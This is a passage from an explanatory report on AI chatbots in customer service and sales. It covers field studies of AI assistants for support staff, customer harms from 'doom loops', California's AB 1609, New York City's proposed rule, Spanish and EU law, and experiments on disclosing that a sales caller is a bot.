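Neither these cases nor Klarna's can show what happens when a firm makes a person hard to find, because no one compared customers who could find one with similar customers who couldn't. They are also the cases that made the news, so they may not be typical. According to Ivanova, a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives found that about one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return. The survey covered every kind of AI project, and a project can fall short of its target and still save money. L'Oréal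 cut its customer service time by 64% while human advisers continued to issue the discount codes.

### Using AI to help the people who answer

L'Oréal's approach avoids much of the problem, because the customer still deals with a person. The best-known study of this kind of help, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), used data on 5,172 support representatives at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, and gave different workers access at different times. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and their customers were less likely to ask for a manager.

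Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed. A firm could use the 15% gain in output to give each customer more time, or to handle the same number of problems with about 13% fewer staff. Using AI to assist workers can therefore also eliminate jobs, but it doesn't require the firm to make the remaining staff hard to reach.

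An experiment at Taobao produced smaller gains. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 representatives who had been in the job for less than a year. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen 2,895 of them an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Representatives could send the suggestion as it was, edit it or ignore it, and customers saw only what they sent.

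Workers used the suggestions in about a fifth of their chats. Access to the assistant cut the time they took to identify the problem by 7.9%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds out of almost eight minutes. Average ratings rose by 0.042 points out of five. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days did not change.

This last result makes sense because the assistant could help workers diagnose a missing refund sooner and explain the next step more clearly, but it didn't change Taobao's rules about what they could offer. It changed the conversation more than the outcome. Workers sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote shorter ones, uploaded fewer pictures and more often just confirmed what the worker had said.

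Alibaba's two Taobao experiments allow a rough comparison between replacing service workers with AI and using AI to help them. The AI agent tested later that year saved far more time than the assistant but lowered ratings by about 0.4 points, while the assistant raised them slightly. The experiments involved different workers and different mixes of problems, so the exact gap means little. Still, the difference in ratings is large, which suggests that customers objected less to the use of AI than to having to deal with it without a person's help.

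The assistant didn't help everyone. Ni and colleagues divided the workers into five groups by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. With the assistant, ratings rose by an estimated 0.812 points in the lowest group and fell by 0.283 in the highest, whose customers also came back more often, by 0.9 percentage points.

Some of this may be due to chance. Workers who get unusually bad ratings one month tend to do better the next, with or without an assistant, and those with unusually good ratings tend to do worse. In the lowest group, the average rating of workers with the assistant rose by 0.797 points between the two periods. The estimated effect is almost the same size, which would mean that none of the improvement would have happened without the assistant. That is unlikely for workers selected for their poor ratings, so the assistant probably helped them less than the estimate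 implies.

The evidence of harm to the best workers is stronger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small decline in quality among the most skilled staff at a different company. Ni and colleagues found signs of a possible cause at Taobao, where the highest-rated workers seem to have used the assistant to handle more conversations at once. These workers took longer to reply, and there is weak evidence that they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within 10 minutes of the end of the chat, so the worker may have moved on before the customer had finished.

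Ni and colleagues recommend that firms tell their best workers when this is happening so that they can correct it. Firms could also leave the assistant off for workers who do well without it. These workers already used it the least, in 18% of their chats compared with 39% in the lowest-rated group.

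## Harm to people who cannot get through, and the laws that respond

A customer who can't reach a person usually loses some time and perhaps a small refund. Some customers lose far more because the damage grows while they wait or a deadline passes. Most evidence of this harm comes from complaints, which show that it happens but not how often. Even so, California has passed a law to address it, effective 1 January 2027, and New York City has proposed a rule.

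### When delay costs more than time

Fraud is the clearest case, because a thief can keep spending until the bank blocks the card. American rules on electronic payments also make customers bear more of the loss the longer they take to report it. Someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft is liable for at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. Customers who don't report unauthorised payments within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows them can be liable for all later ones that a report would have prevented.

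Under the same rules, a customer counts as having notified the bank once they have taken reasonable steps to do so, even if no particular employee gets the message. So reporting the theft to the bank's chatbot may be enough. But the customer might later have to prove they made the report, and a chatbot that replies with general advice about card safety has not blocked the card.

A locked account can do as much damage even when no thief is involved. Someone who can't log in to their banking app can't reach the chatbot inside it, and their rent is still due. Delay in resolving a debt adds interest and late fees. It may also use up the 30 days in which an American can dispute the debt in writing and make a collector pause until it has verified the claim. The time to claim a wrongly refused refund can also run out. The customer who is short $40 generally has 60 days from the bank's statement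 to report the error.

Chatbots have done particularly badly with disputes about money. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that New York City, in arguing for its rule, cited a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. In the earlier example, where a representative takes 10 minutes and a chatbot two, a customer who tries the bot first would save almost four minutes on average on a return but lose about 20 seconds on a billing dispute. The survey predates AI agents that can issue refunds, so the gap may have narrowed at firms that use them.

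According to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), the city also cited new research by Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy and Protect Borrowers, a group that sues financial companies and campaigns for tighter rules. The harms the city itself lists are unresolved billing errors, unauthorised charges, refunds people can't get and accounts they can't access.

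Health can be at stake as well as money. Brinsa describes an anonymous comment to the city from someone whose pharmacy had called about a prescription. The customer had to shout at an automated phone line for over four minutes to give the staff the details they needed. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dose, the customer had to go to the pharmacy in person or give up on the prescription. The customer wanted only a way to leave a message, not a direct line to a person.

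### What an American regulator found in 2023

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) raised these problems before most banks had adopted language models. About 37% of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and all ten of the largest banks had one, according to Kiplinger's *AI ChatBots Create Risks, Frustration for Bank Customers, Report Says*. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* concluded that firms had introduced chatbots largely to reduce the cost of human staff.

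Compliance Week reported that the CFPB had received many complaints from people who got stuck in "doom loops" while trying to dispute a transaction or fix an account. The agency warned that the circumstances "could be dire and urgent" when people need help from their bank, according to Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023).

The CFPB's evidence can't show how often this happened, because people complain when something goes wrong and nobody counted how many had the same trouble with a human representative. The bureau also cited a claim by UJET, which sells contact-centre software, that 78% of consumers turn to a person after automated service fails them. Most of the bots it studied gave preset answers or sent people to a page of common questions, so its findings on what the software could do are out of date, but its warning about people who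 have no way to reach a person still applies.

### Older and disabled customers, and people with limited English

There is very little evidence on whether these customers fare worse. The CFPB's Erie Meyer said that the work on doom loops was the first that Meyer's extended and "sometimes elderly" family had understood at once, because they hated being stuck with a robot (Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023)). This is an anecdote, and many younger people also hate being stuck with a robot.

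Chatbots probably harm some customers and help others. A voice bot that mishears a stroke survivor can make a phone line useless to them, while a text chatbot may be the easiest channel for someone who is deaf. Current language models can converse in many languages, but the representative who takes over may speak only English, so service could get worse at the handoff for a customer with limited English. A study would have to compare the same customers' success with a bot and with a person. A firm that already records language preferences could run one.

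Brinsa points out that time matters too. Someone disputing a refund on their lunch break has to stop sooner than someone with a free afternoon, so this kind of sludge most harms the customers with the least time, whatever their age.

### Who is responsible when the bot is wrong

A chatbot can also give a customer a wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

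In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees, some 15 months after the chat. Small-claims decisions like this don't bind other courts, but few judges are likely to take the airline's side.

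New York City has proposed adding the same principle to its rules. A general provision would make using or relying on a technology no defence to breaking any law that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces. The department is already suing CarGurus, a car-shopping site, over alleged junk fees, false advertising and a misleading chatbot, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

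A firm that must honour its chatbot's promises has a reason to prevent it from making any, so liability may leave more customers with polite replies and no decision.

### California's 15-minute rule

AB 1609 was much stricter when Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced it in January 2026. It would have required firms to provide a live representative within five minutes of a request, by chat or phone (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The Assembly passed an amended version by 56 votes to 16 in May (LegiScan, *CA AB1609*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 28 September.

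The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and protects people whose account address is in California. The full text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), sets out what these businesses have to do:

- During business hours, give customers a simple way to ask for a representative in every channel where the firm provides customer service.
- Make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes of the request, or give them a specific appointment within one business day.
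- Once a representative has answered, make a good-faith effort to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and all of them together to an hour.
- Never present a chatbot as human, and clearly disclose that it is a machine if a reasonable person would be likely to think otherwise.
- Display the customer service phone number on the website, if the firm sells online and has such a number.

Under the final law, the 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a person, so time spent with the bot before asking doesn't count. A stricter earlier draft required a firm whose chatbot answered a call to try to provide a person within 15 minutes of the call itself, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

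Business hours have to cover 10 hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over a full week. Someone who discovers a fraud at 11 on a Friday night may therefore have no right to speak to a person until Monday. The time limits also don't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

Several of the exemptions cover the kinds of service that supporters cited when arguing for the bill. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) said that delays could affect access to medication, health care, travel and utility accounts. But the law exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments, bills and insurance. It also exempts phone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. Firms covered by the state's rules on pharmacist consultations can meet the deadline by returning a call within one business hour, which would at least have helped the New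 York commenter. Credit bureaus are exempt altogether, although Inman's coverage of the CFPB's report included a complaint against one of them, Experian.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. How well it deters companies depends on what prosecutors and courts count as one violation. In the earlier example, a bank gained an average of $27.60, mostly in unpaid refunds, from each customer its chatbot kept from reaching staff. If each of those customers counts as a violation, a $10,000 penalty exceeds the bank's total gain even if prosecutors prove only one case in 360. If a badly designed chatbot counts as a single violation however many customers it blocks, a large bank could treat the penalty as a minor expense.

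### Whether the law covers someone who hasn't bought anything

The definition of a customer service chatbot covers enquiries before a sale, because it includes help for "prospective and existing customers" with anything the business sells or delivers. The disclosure rules apply to anyone who uses such a chatbot, so a large retailer can't present its sales chatbot as a person.

A first-time shopper's right to reach a person is less certain, because the law gives that right to a "customer". It defines a customer as a California resident and determines residence by the address on the person's account, which a first-time shopper doesn't have. But the duty covers help with goods or services "offered by" the business, including services the customer will pay for later, which suggests that lawmakers had future buyers in mind. Prosecutors or courts will have to decide whether first-time shoppers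 are covered. An existing customer who asks about a second product has a much stronger claim.

The law is similarly unclear about free services. It excludes a service, or part of one, that has a free option with a paid upgrade available later. This plainly excludes many free apps. A bank might argue that it also excludes a free current account that customers can upgrade for a fee, which would leave the customer with the missing $40 with no right to reach a person. Legislators seem unlikely to have wanted this, but the wording could support it.

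### New York City's proposal

The city's consumer department proposed its rule on 20 October 2026. According to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026), the rule would apply to companies of any size that do business in the city. It would cover any system in which technology handles all or nearly all of the communication, including old-fashioned phone menus.

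Businesses would have to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person, even if no one is likely to be fooled (Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). A business that promises customer service would break the rule if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong information. California's law gives customers a way out of a bad chatbot but sets no similar standard for the help the chatbot provides.

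Under New York City's draft rule, a business that offers no way to reach a person is presumed to be in violation, but it can try to prove otherwise. The standard option is a single step, such as pressing zero or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can instead choose from seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form and a callback. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) described a stricter proposal, in which businesses must connect people to a person quickly when a chatbot can't help.

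Businesses would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including the number of contacts resolved without a transfer to a person and the number from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Together, these two figures are harder to manipulate than a containment rate, because a customer who comes back the next day no longer looks like a success. They would still miss customers who return after four days or give up. On the website Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa points out that the required logs record whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or got an alternative, but not whether anyone then corrected the charge.

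Violators would owe restitution to the people they harmed, plus fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. For a business that has kept many small refunds, restitution could cost far more than the fines.

None of this is in force. The department scheduled a hearing for 19 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. Commissioner Samuel Levine said the start date depends on how many comments arrive, and companies will then get a transition period. The department needs the rule because it currently must complete a lengthy rulemaking process before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A bill introduced on 12 November would remove that requirement, and another proposal, the POWER Act, would let consumers sue businesses themselves.

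Most other American laws on chatbots are about disclosure or children's safety. According to *NYC Proposes Rule To End AI Chatbot Doom Loops* (Farrington, 2026), Maine and Utah require disclosure in some cases, and no state bans AI customer service outright.

### Spain, the European Union and Washington

Spain has set a stricter target than California. Its customer service law, Law 10/2025, applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. They can't rely on automated answering alone, and they must answer 95% of phone requests for a person within three minutes on average. The law took effect in December 2025, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt.

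Spain's target of 95% of calls gives a firm some room when demand suddenly rises, and an inspector can check it against the phone records. However, the remaining 5% could include calls from the people with the most difficult problems. California's law covers each customer, but a firm can comply by making a good-faith effort, which is harder to check.

The European Union gives a narrower right to people who buy financial services at a distance, for example online. Under Directive 2023/2673, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, a consumer using a firm's online tools can ask for a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The person has to explain the product in the same language as the pre-contract information. This helps a customer choosing a loan much more than a bank customer with a missing $40, because the right is to an explanation of the contract,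 not a decision on a dispute. In California, by contrast, people who already have an account have the clearest right.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Time limit for reaching a person |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | In force from 1 January 2027 | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| New York City | Proposed | None; the business can offer alternatives if the queue is too long |
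| Spain, Law 10/2025 | In force; firms must adapt by 28 December | Three minutes on average for 95% of phone requests |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | Applies from 19 June 2026 | None |

The United States gives customers no general federal right to reach a person. In August 2024 the Biden administration said that the CFPB would draft a rule to let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but no such rule followed. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from July 2025 that has not been enacted, would make firms tell callers when they are using AI and transfer them to a person in the United States on request.

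Federal supervision has meanwhile shrunk. Protect Borrowers says that the CFPB planned only a few dozen examinations of financial firms for 2026, all virtual. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked for views on how existing law applies to AI in finance, but their request creates no duties. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) replied in August on behalf of its low-income clients. In a survey of 4,073 American adults by Consumer Reports (2026), 57% said existing laws were inadequate to protect them from the risks of AI in financial services. This measures public worry, since few respondents can have known what the laws require.

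### The case against a right to a person

Business groups opposed AB 1609 throughout, though some of their strongest objections apply only to earlier drafts. In April, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the bill covered free services and seemed to protect even a Californian temporarily studying in New York. The coalition also objected that the bill seemed to require phone support with no more than 10 minutes on hold in total. The final law mostly excludes free services, allows an hour on hold and doesn't require firms without phone support to introduce it. It still protects the student if their account address is in California.

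The objection to rigid deadlines is more serious. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the five-minute version as too rigid, and simple queueing theory shows why a fixed limit can be hard to meet. Suppose a bank has 10 representatives and calls last six minutes on average, so they can handle at most 100 an hour. If 90 people call each hour at random times, and nobody hangs up, the average wait is about four minutes. If making it easier to leave the chatbot increases this to 97 calls, the average wait rises to about 18 minutes, and people with urgent problems would wait behind people who could have used the bot.

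By the same calculation, though, an 11th representative cuts the average wait for those 97 callers to under three minutes. The bank needs 10% more staff to handle 8% more calls, which is a real expense but a feasible one. California also lets the bank book appointments when the queue is long. Sudden surges are harder to plan for, and the law excuses firms for unforeseen circumstances, emergencies and computer or telecoms outages.

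Companies also object to vague duties. In June CalChamber (2026) asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute requirement, or only one who could resolve the issue, and whether callbacks and appointments would count. The final law accepts appointments. It defines a representative as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business, so the representative doesn't have to be able to resolve the issue.

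Some vagueness remains, and it mostly helps the firms. They meet the good-faith standard if they use "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A bank that sensibly plans for 15-minute waits and sometimes misses the target should be safe. A bank that plans badly but documents it well might also be safe, though a prosecutor could challenge it. New York's phrase "repeatedly and unreasonably" is at least as open to argument.

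### The missing $40 under full compliance

California's law most helps customers who have no way to reach a person. During business hours, it will be illegal for a large firm's chatbot to respond to "human" by repeating the same menu. But the law doesn't require a visible button. A firm complies if its system responds to "commonly understood commands", such as "human", which many Americans already yell at phone bots. The law therefore doesn't help customers who don't think to try such a command.

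California's law does not cover the chatbot's own failures. A chatbot may misread a complaint, lack permission to file a dispute, and keep trying until the customer asks for a person. Taobao's late handoffs, which came only after customers had become frustrated, would be legal in California if those customers had not asked for a person sooner.

The law also still allows some waiting and repetition. A customer might spend 10 minutes with the bank's bot before asking for a person, then wait 15 minutes for a representative who has seen none of the chat. That representative can't issue refunds and transfers the customer to another team without passing on the details, and that team does the same. The later waits can add up to an hour. After 85 minutes, not counting the conversations with staff, the customer may hear only that the bank will look into it, and the bank will have met every deadline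 in the law without returning the $40.

Researchers could find out how often this happens, because whether the law protects a customer depends on the address on their account. A national bank that gives the new rights only to Californians could compare how many disputes end in a correction for Californians and for similar customers in other states, before and after 1 January. If Californians reach staff sooner but get no more of their money back, the problem is what the staff are allowed to do.

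Older federal rules on electronic payments already regulate how banks handle reported errors. Once a customer reports that a cash machine paid out too little, the bank generally has 10 business days to investigate. If it needs longer, it usually has to credit the money provisionally, though it can first require written confirmation of a spoken complaint. These deadlines apply whether the customer told a person or an automated system, as long as the bank's system records the report as a dispute.

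## Whether the same reactions appear in sales enquiries

Unlike the customer who is short $40, someone asking a bank about a new loan doesn't yet have a problem to resolve. If the chatbot is no help, they have lost only a few minutes and can try another bank. The bank also wants to talk to them, because it earns nothing if they abandon the enquiry.

These differences suggest that some reactions should be weaker in sales than in support. Anger should be rarer, because few people arrive at a sales chat after an hour on hold. Buyers should also be less ready to assume that the company is using the bot to cut costs at their expense. The bot's lack of authority should matter less too, at least until the buyer wants to negotiate, because answering a question about interest rates requires no authority.

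Impatience should matter more in sales enquiries than in disputes, because a buyer with gatekeeper aversion can go to a competitor without complaining to anyone, while a customer with a dispute has to keep asking for a human at the one bank that can return the money. Buyers may also be warier of the chatbot's advice, since the lender installed it to sell loans.

There is less evidence on sales than on support, and the results conflict. In one experiment, telling people they were talking to a bot cut sales by about four fifths. In another, a bot that introduced itself as AI sold about as well as human staff.

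### Selling loans by phone in 2019

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The calls offered loan renewals and followed a tight script. The researchers randomly assigned customers to six groups. Some got a call from a person and others from a chatbot, which told them what it was at the start, later or not at all.

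When customers were not told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. Telling them at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. At that rate, if 20 in 100 customers would have bought without the disclosure, only about four would buy with it.

The bot was just as competent whether or not customers knew it was a machine, so its performance can't explain the drop. This is algorithm aversion, and it is far stronger than what Kagan and colleagues found when they asked people to choose between a bot and a person. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and had shorter calls. They thought the bot knew less and had less empathy.

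The drop was smaller when customers had used AI before, and when the disclosure came late. Late disclosure presumably helps because customers already like the offer by the time they find out. A large firm would struggle to justify disclosing late under AB 1609, which forbids presenting a chatbot as human.

### Shoppers who asked a question

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied an experiment that a large international shopping platform ran in September and October 2023 on 44,614 shoppers who had contacted it for help before buying. About two thirds got a chatbot built on a language model. The rest got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available.

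Shoppers with the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average, or about 27 cents each. The gain came from more people buying, roughly 7% instead of 6%, while the average order stayed about the same size. They didn't return more of what they bought or rate it lower, so there is no sign that the chatbot led them to buy things they regretted.

This result shows only that a chatbot is better than no help, not that it is better than a person. But the comparison was realistic, because the platform kept its few human representatives for customers who had already bought something. It considered questions before a purchase less urgent. A firm can therefore want sales enquiries without wanting to pay people to answer them.

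The platform also tested human staff alone, and a chatbot that passed unresolved questions to staff. Shoppers spent 3.7% more with the chatbot alone than with staff alone, but the margin of error runs from about 6% less to 14% more. For these purchases, which averaged about $27, the chatbot alone and staff alone were roughly equal.

In the published figures, about 7.4% of shoppers bought something when a person answered, compared with about 6% when nobody did. By this estimate, the platform lost nearly a fifth of purchases when nobody answered, and the chatbot recovered almost all of them.

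Shoppers who had the chatbot with staff behind it spent 25% more than those who got no help, 11.5% more than those who dealt only with staff, and about 7.5% more than those who had only the chatbot. The evidence for the 11.5% figure is weak. Fang and colleagues didn't test the 7.5% difference, and it could be due to chance, but it is still the best available hint that being able to reach a person adds something to a good sales bot.

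The researchers disclose in the paper that two of them were consultants to the platform during the project and a third worked there. They also studied six other uses of AI at the platform and reported the failures, including AI-written advertisement titles that drew fewer views and clicks.

### The trial on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest and most recent trial. It tested Javo, an AI sales agent that Tannenbaum's own firm sells and trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, 100 websites, including those of furniture shops, hotels, language schools and wealth advisers, randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of the site.

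Some visitors saw no agent, some saw Javo, and some saw an agent that looked the same but ran on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. On 20 sites that already had live chat, some visitors got the usual human staff. Both AI agents told visitors they were AI.

On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a margin of error from 5.1% to 14.9%. The comparison is fair because chance alone decided who saw the agent and because it includes the roughly 92% of visitors who never typed a message.

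The comparison with human staff is less reliable. Among visitors who chatted during staffed hours, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a promising sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. The websites randomly assigned the type of chat, but visitors decided whether to use it. Across the trial, 8.07% of visitors offered Javo wrote to it, compared with 5.80% of those offered human chat. The two groups who chatted may therefore have already differed in how keen they were to buy.

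Suppose 1,000 visitors are offered an AI chat and another 1,000 a human chat, and 81 use the AI while 58 use the human chat. If about 11% of the people who chat then buy, that is nine buyers among the AI users and six or seven among those who chat with staff. The AI may have led to two or three extra sales, or it may have attracted people who were about to buy anyway and had a quick question about delivery. To find out, the researcher has to compare sales across all 1,000 visitors offered each kind of chat, including those who didn't use it. Tannenbaum planned to make that comparison and to calculate how much the choice to chat could have skewed the result, but reports neither.

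Customers seemed equally happy with the chatbot Javo and human staff, rating them 4.42 and 4.43 out of five, although only about one in 10 people who chatted answered the survey. In Taobao's support chats, by contrast, the AI agent lowered ratings by about 0.4 points. The difference fits the prediction that people mind a bot less when nothing has gone wrong, but the bots and customers were also different.

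Visitors made 0.18 complaints per 1,000 with Javo and 0.20 with no agent. The paper gives no complaint rate for human chat. It also gives no handoff rate, even though Javo could pass visitors to a person on request and the plan included measuring handoffs. The trial therefore can't show how many buyers wanted a person or how many reached one.

Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% more than having no agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent brought in about 6% less than having no agent. That would be surprising, because more than nine in 10 visitors never wrote to the GPT-5.2 agent. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy.

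The direction of the results is believable, but the 16.9% increase in revenue is large enough to need an explanation. The two agents were identical until a visitor wrote something, so any difference in revenue has to come from the 8% who did. Those visitors were 21.6% more likely to buy with Javo. For this to raise total revenue by 16.9%, they would have to account for nearly four fifths of the sites' revenue, or their orders would have to be much larger with Javo. In the plan, Tannenbaum expected a difference of only 1% to 4%.

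### Why disclosure was disastrous in one case and harmless in another

Two further studies of phone calls help narrow down the reasons. In an experiment by Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), a voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers who used YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. Disclosing that the caller was a bot cut the drivers' response rate by about 11%. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones in calls asking borrowers to repay overdue loans.

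| Study | Contact | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Firm calls about a loan | Disclosed bot and undisclosed bot | Purchases down by more than 79.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Platform calls about freight | Disclosed bot and undisclosed bot | Responses down by about 11% |
| Choi and colleagues | Lender calls about a debt | AI and human callers | AI substantially less effective |
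| Fang and colleagues | Shopper opens a chat | Bot and human staff | No clear difference in sales |
| Tannenbaum | Visitor opens a chat | Disclosed bot and human staff | No clear difference among those who chatted |

All the bad results for bots come from calls that the firm made. This makes sense because people who get an unexpected sales call are often looking for a reason to hang up, and hearing that the caller is automated gives them one. A visitor who opens a chat already wants an answer. Business buyers also dislike unwanted contact in general. In a Gartner survey (2025), 73% said they actively avoided suppliers who sent them irrelevant messages.

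But the truck drivers hadn't asked for a call either, and disclosure put off far fewer of them. The call offered them paid work from a platform they already used, which is more welcome than a sales pitch. Responding to a call is also a much smaller step than taking out a loan, so the 11% and the 79.7% don't measure the same thing. Still, an unsolicited call can't be enough on its own to cause such a large drop.

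The request itself probably matters as well, because taking out a loan is a more serious commitment than placing a $27 order. Choi and colleagues suggest that AI callers are worse than people at getting borrowers to make promises that feel binding, which would also make it harder for them to sell loans. When people took over from the AI six days after the missed payment, they closed much of the gap but, as with Taobao's late escalations, not all of it. A year later, borrowers who had first heard from an AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom people had called throughout, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

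The website trial included some expensive purchases, such as furniture orders above $500, but it covered only three to 12 sites in each industry, too few to show whether buyers reacted differently when making them. On the three financial advisory sites, Javo could explain services and book consultations but couldn't recommend an investment, so the trial doesn't show that people will buy financial products such as pensions from a chatbot.

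Better technology is a less convincing explanation for the difference than it first appears, because the 2019 bot already sold as well as proficient staff when customers did not know it was a bot. A better model could have helped only by changing what customers expect when they are told they are talking to a bot. Quality does matter when a bot competes with a person. According to Tannenbaum, Javo asked about a visitor's needs before recommending anything in 82% of chats, compared with 81% for human staff and 61% for the GPT-5.2 agent.

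Familiarity with AI could have changed those expectations. Luo and colleagues found a smaller drop among customers with experience of AI, and many more people have such experience now. But familiarity could also worsen expectations, since customers who have used a company chatbot may mainly remember that it failed. Researchers would have to repeat the loan calls with today's customers to measure the effect.

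The studies also differ in whom they count. The loan experiment counted customers who were put off as soon as they heard the word "bot". The website trial's comparison with human staff left out anyone who didn't open the chat because of the AI label. More visitors wrote to Javo than to staff, which suggests that the label didn't deter many people. However, the Javo figure covers all 100 sites and the staff figure only 20, and the human chat became a message form outside working hours.

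The most likely explanation is that disclosure reduced sales so much in the 2019 study because the bot interrupted people to ask for a large commitment. This is still a judgement, because none of these studies varied who started the contact while keeping the offer the same. A lender could test it by randomly offering website visitors either a bot or a person, both honestly labelled, and counting the loans taken out by everyone in each group.

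### How preferences change as a sale progresses

A buyer may also want a person at one stage of a sale and a machine at another. Adam, Roethke and Benlian (2023) tested this with sales emails in *Human vs. Automated Sales Agents*, through a field experiment on 325 people and an online experiment on 408. Customers first decided whether to show interest in an offer, then whether to provide their contact details.

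Spend Network's *How to Decide Between Human and Automated Sales Agents* found that customers were about 95% to 195% more likely to show interest when a sales email came from a person rather than an automated agent, because a person felt more present. But they were about 60% to 80% less likely to give a person their contact details, since they expected an automated agent to do this task better and with less effort on their part.

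Together, these figures don't clearly favour either the automated agent or a person. Suppose an automated agent emails 1,000 people, 100 show interest and 50 of those leave their details. If the percentages describe changes in probability, a person emailing the same number would interest 195 to 295 people, but only 10% to 20% of those would leave their details. The person would therefore get 20 to 59 people's details, compared with the automated agent's 50.

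Some of the reversal may also reflect who remained at the second step. If a friendly email from a person attracts people who are only mildly curious, more of them will drop out when they have to do something. Those who reply to a machine may be keener to begin with. In that case, customers' preferences needn't have changed between the two steps.

Adam and colleagues also tried combining a person with an automated agent. In the online experiment, customers responded better to the combination than to the automated agent alone, but in the field experiment it made no difference. Spend Network suggests that busy customers didn't notice how the person and the agent had divided the work.

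Both steps come early in a sale, so the study can't show whom buyers want when they are ready to sign. Conversica, which sells AI sales agents, asked business buyers about the whole process. Nearly 60% preferred AI early on, and a person was slightly more popular than AI only when buyers were ready to purchase. This contradicts the finding that a person is better at winning initial interest. The experiments are more reliable on that point because they recorded what people did. Conversica's buyers may also have been thinking of doing their own research rather than receiving a sales email.

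### Business buyers who want no salesperson until they need one

Gartner (2026) asked 645 business buyers about their purchases in August and September 2025. Buying without a sales representative appealed to 67%, up from 61% a year earlier. This seems to conflict with research on customer support, which suggests that buyers would strongly want a person because business purchases are often expensive and hard to reverse. However, 69% preferred to check what AI had told them with a sales representative.

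At least 36% of buyers must have given both answers. The two are compatible if buyers want to decide when a salesperson gets involved. Few buyers could have meant that salespeople were useless, because salespeople were still the most important source of information when buyers were researching their needs, choosing a supplier and winning support for it within their company, or finalising the purchase.

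Buyers were almost evenly split on whether generative AI (51%) or a sales representative (49%) was more likely to mislead them, so a belief that salespeople are more honest does not explain why buyers check with them. Buyers may want someone who can be held responsible for a specific promise, such as a delivery date, before they risk their own reputation at work by relying on it.

Buyers can get that reassurance from sources other than the seller. According to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, buyers use AI for speed and breadth, then check its output against trusted outside sources. Gartner (2026) found that buyers who were confident in their decision were twice as likely to report a high-quality deal. This doesn't show that a salesperson gave them the confidence, since a good deal can also make a buyer confident. Both firms sell research and advice to companies that want to sell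 more.

### When a qualified buyer can't reach a salesperson

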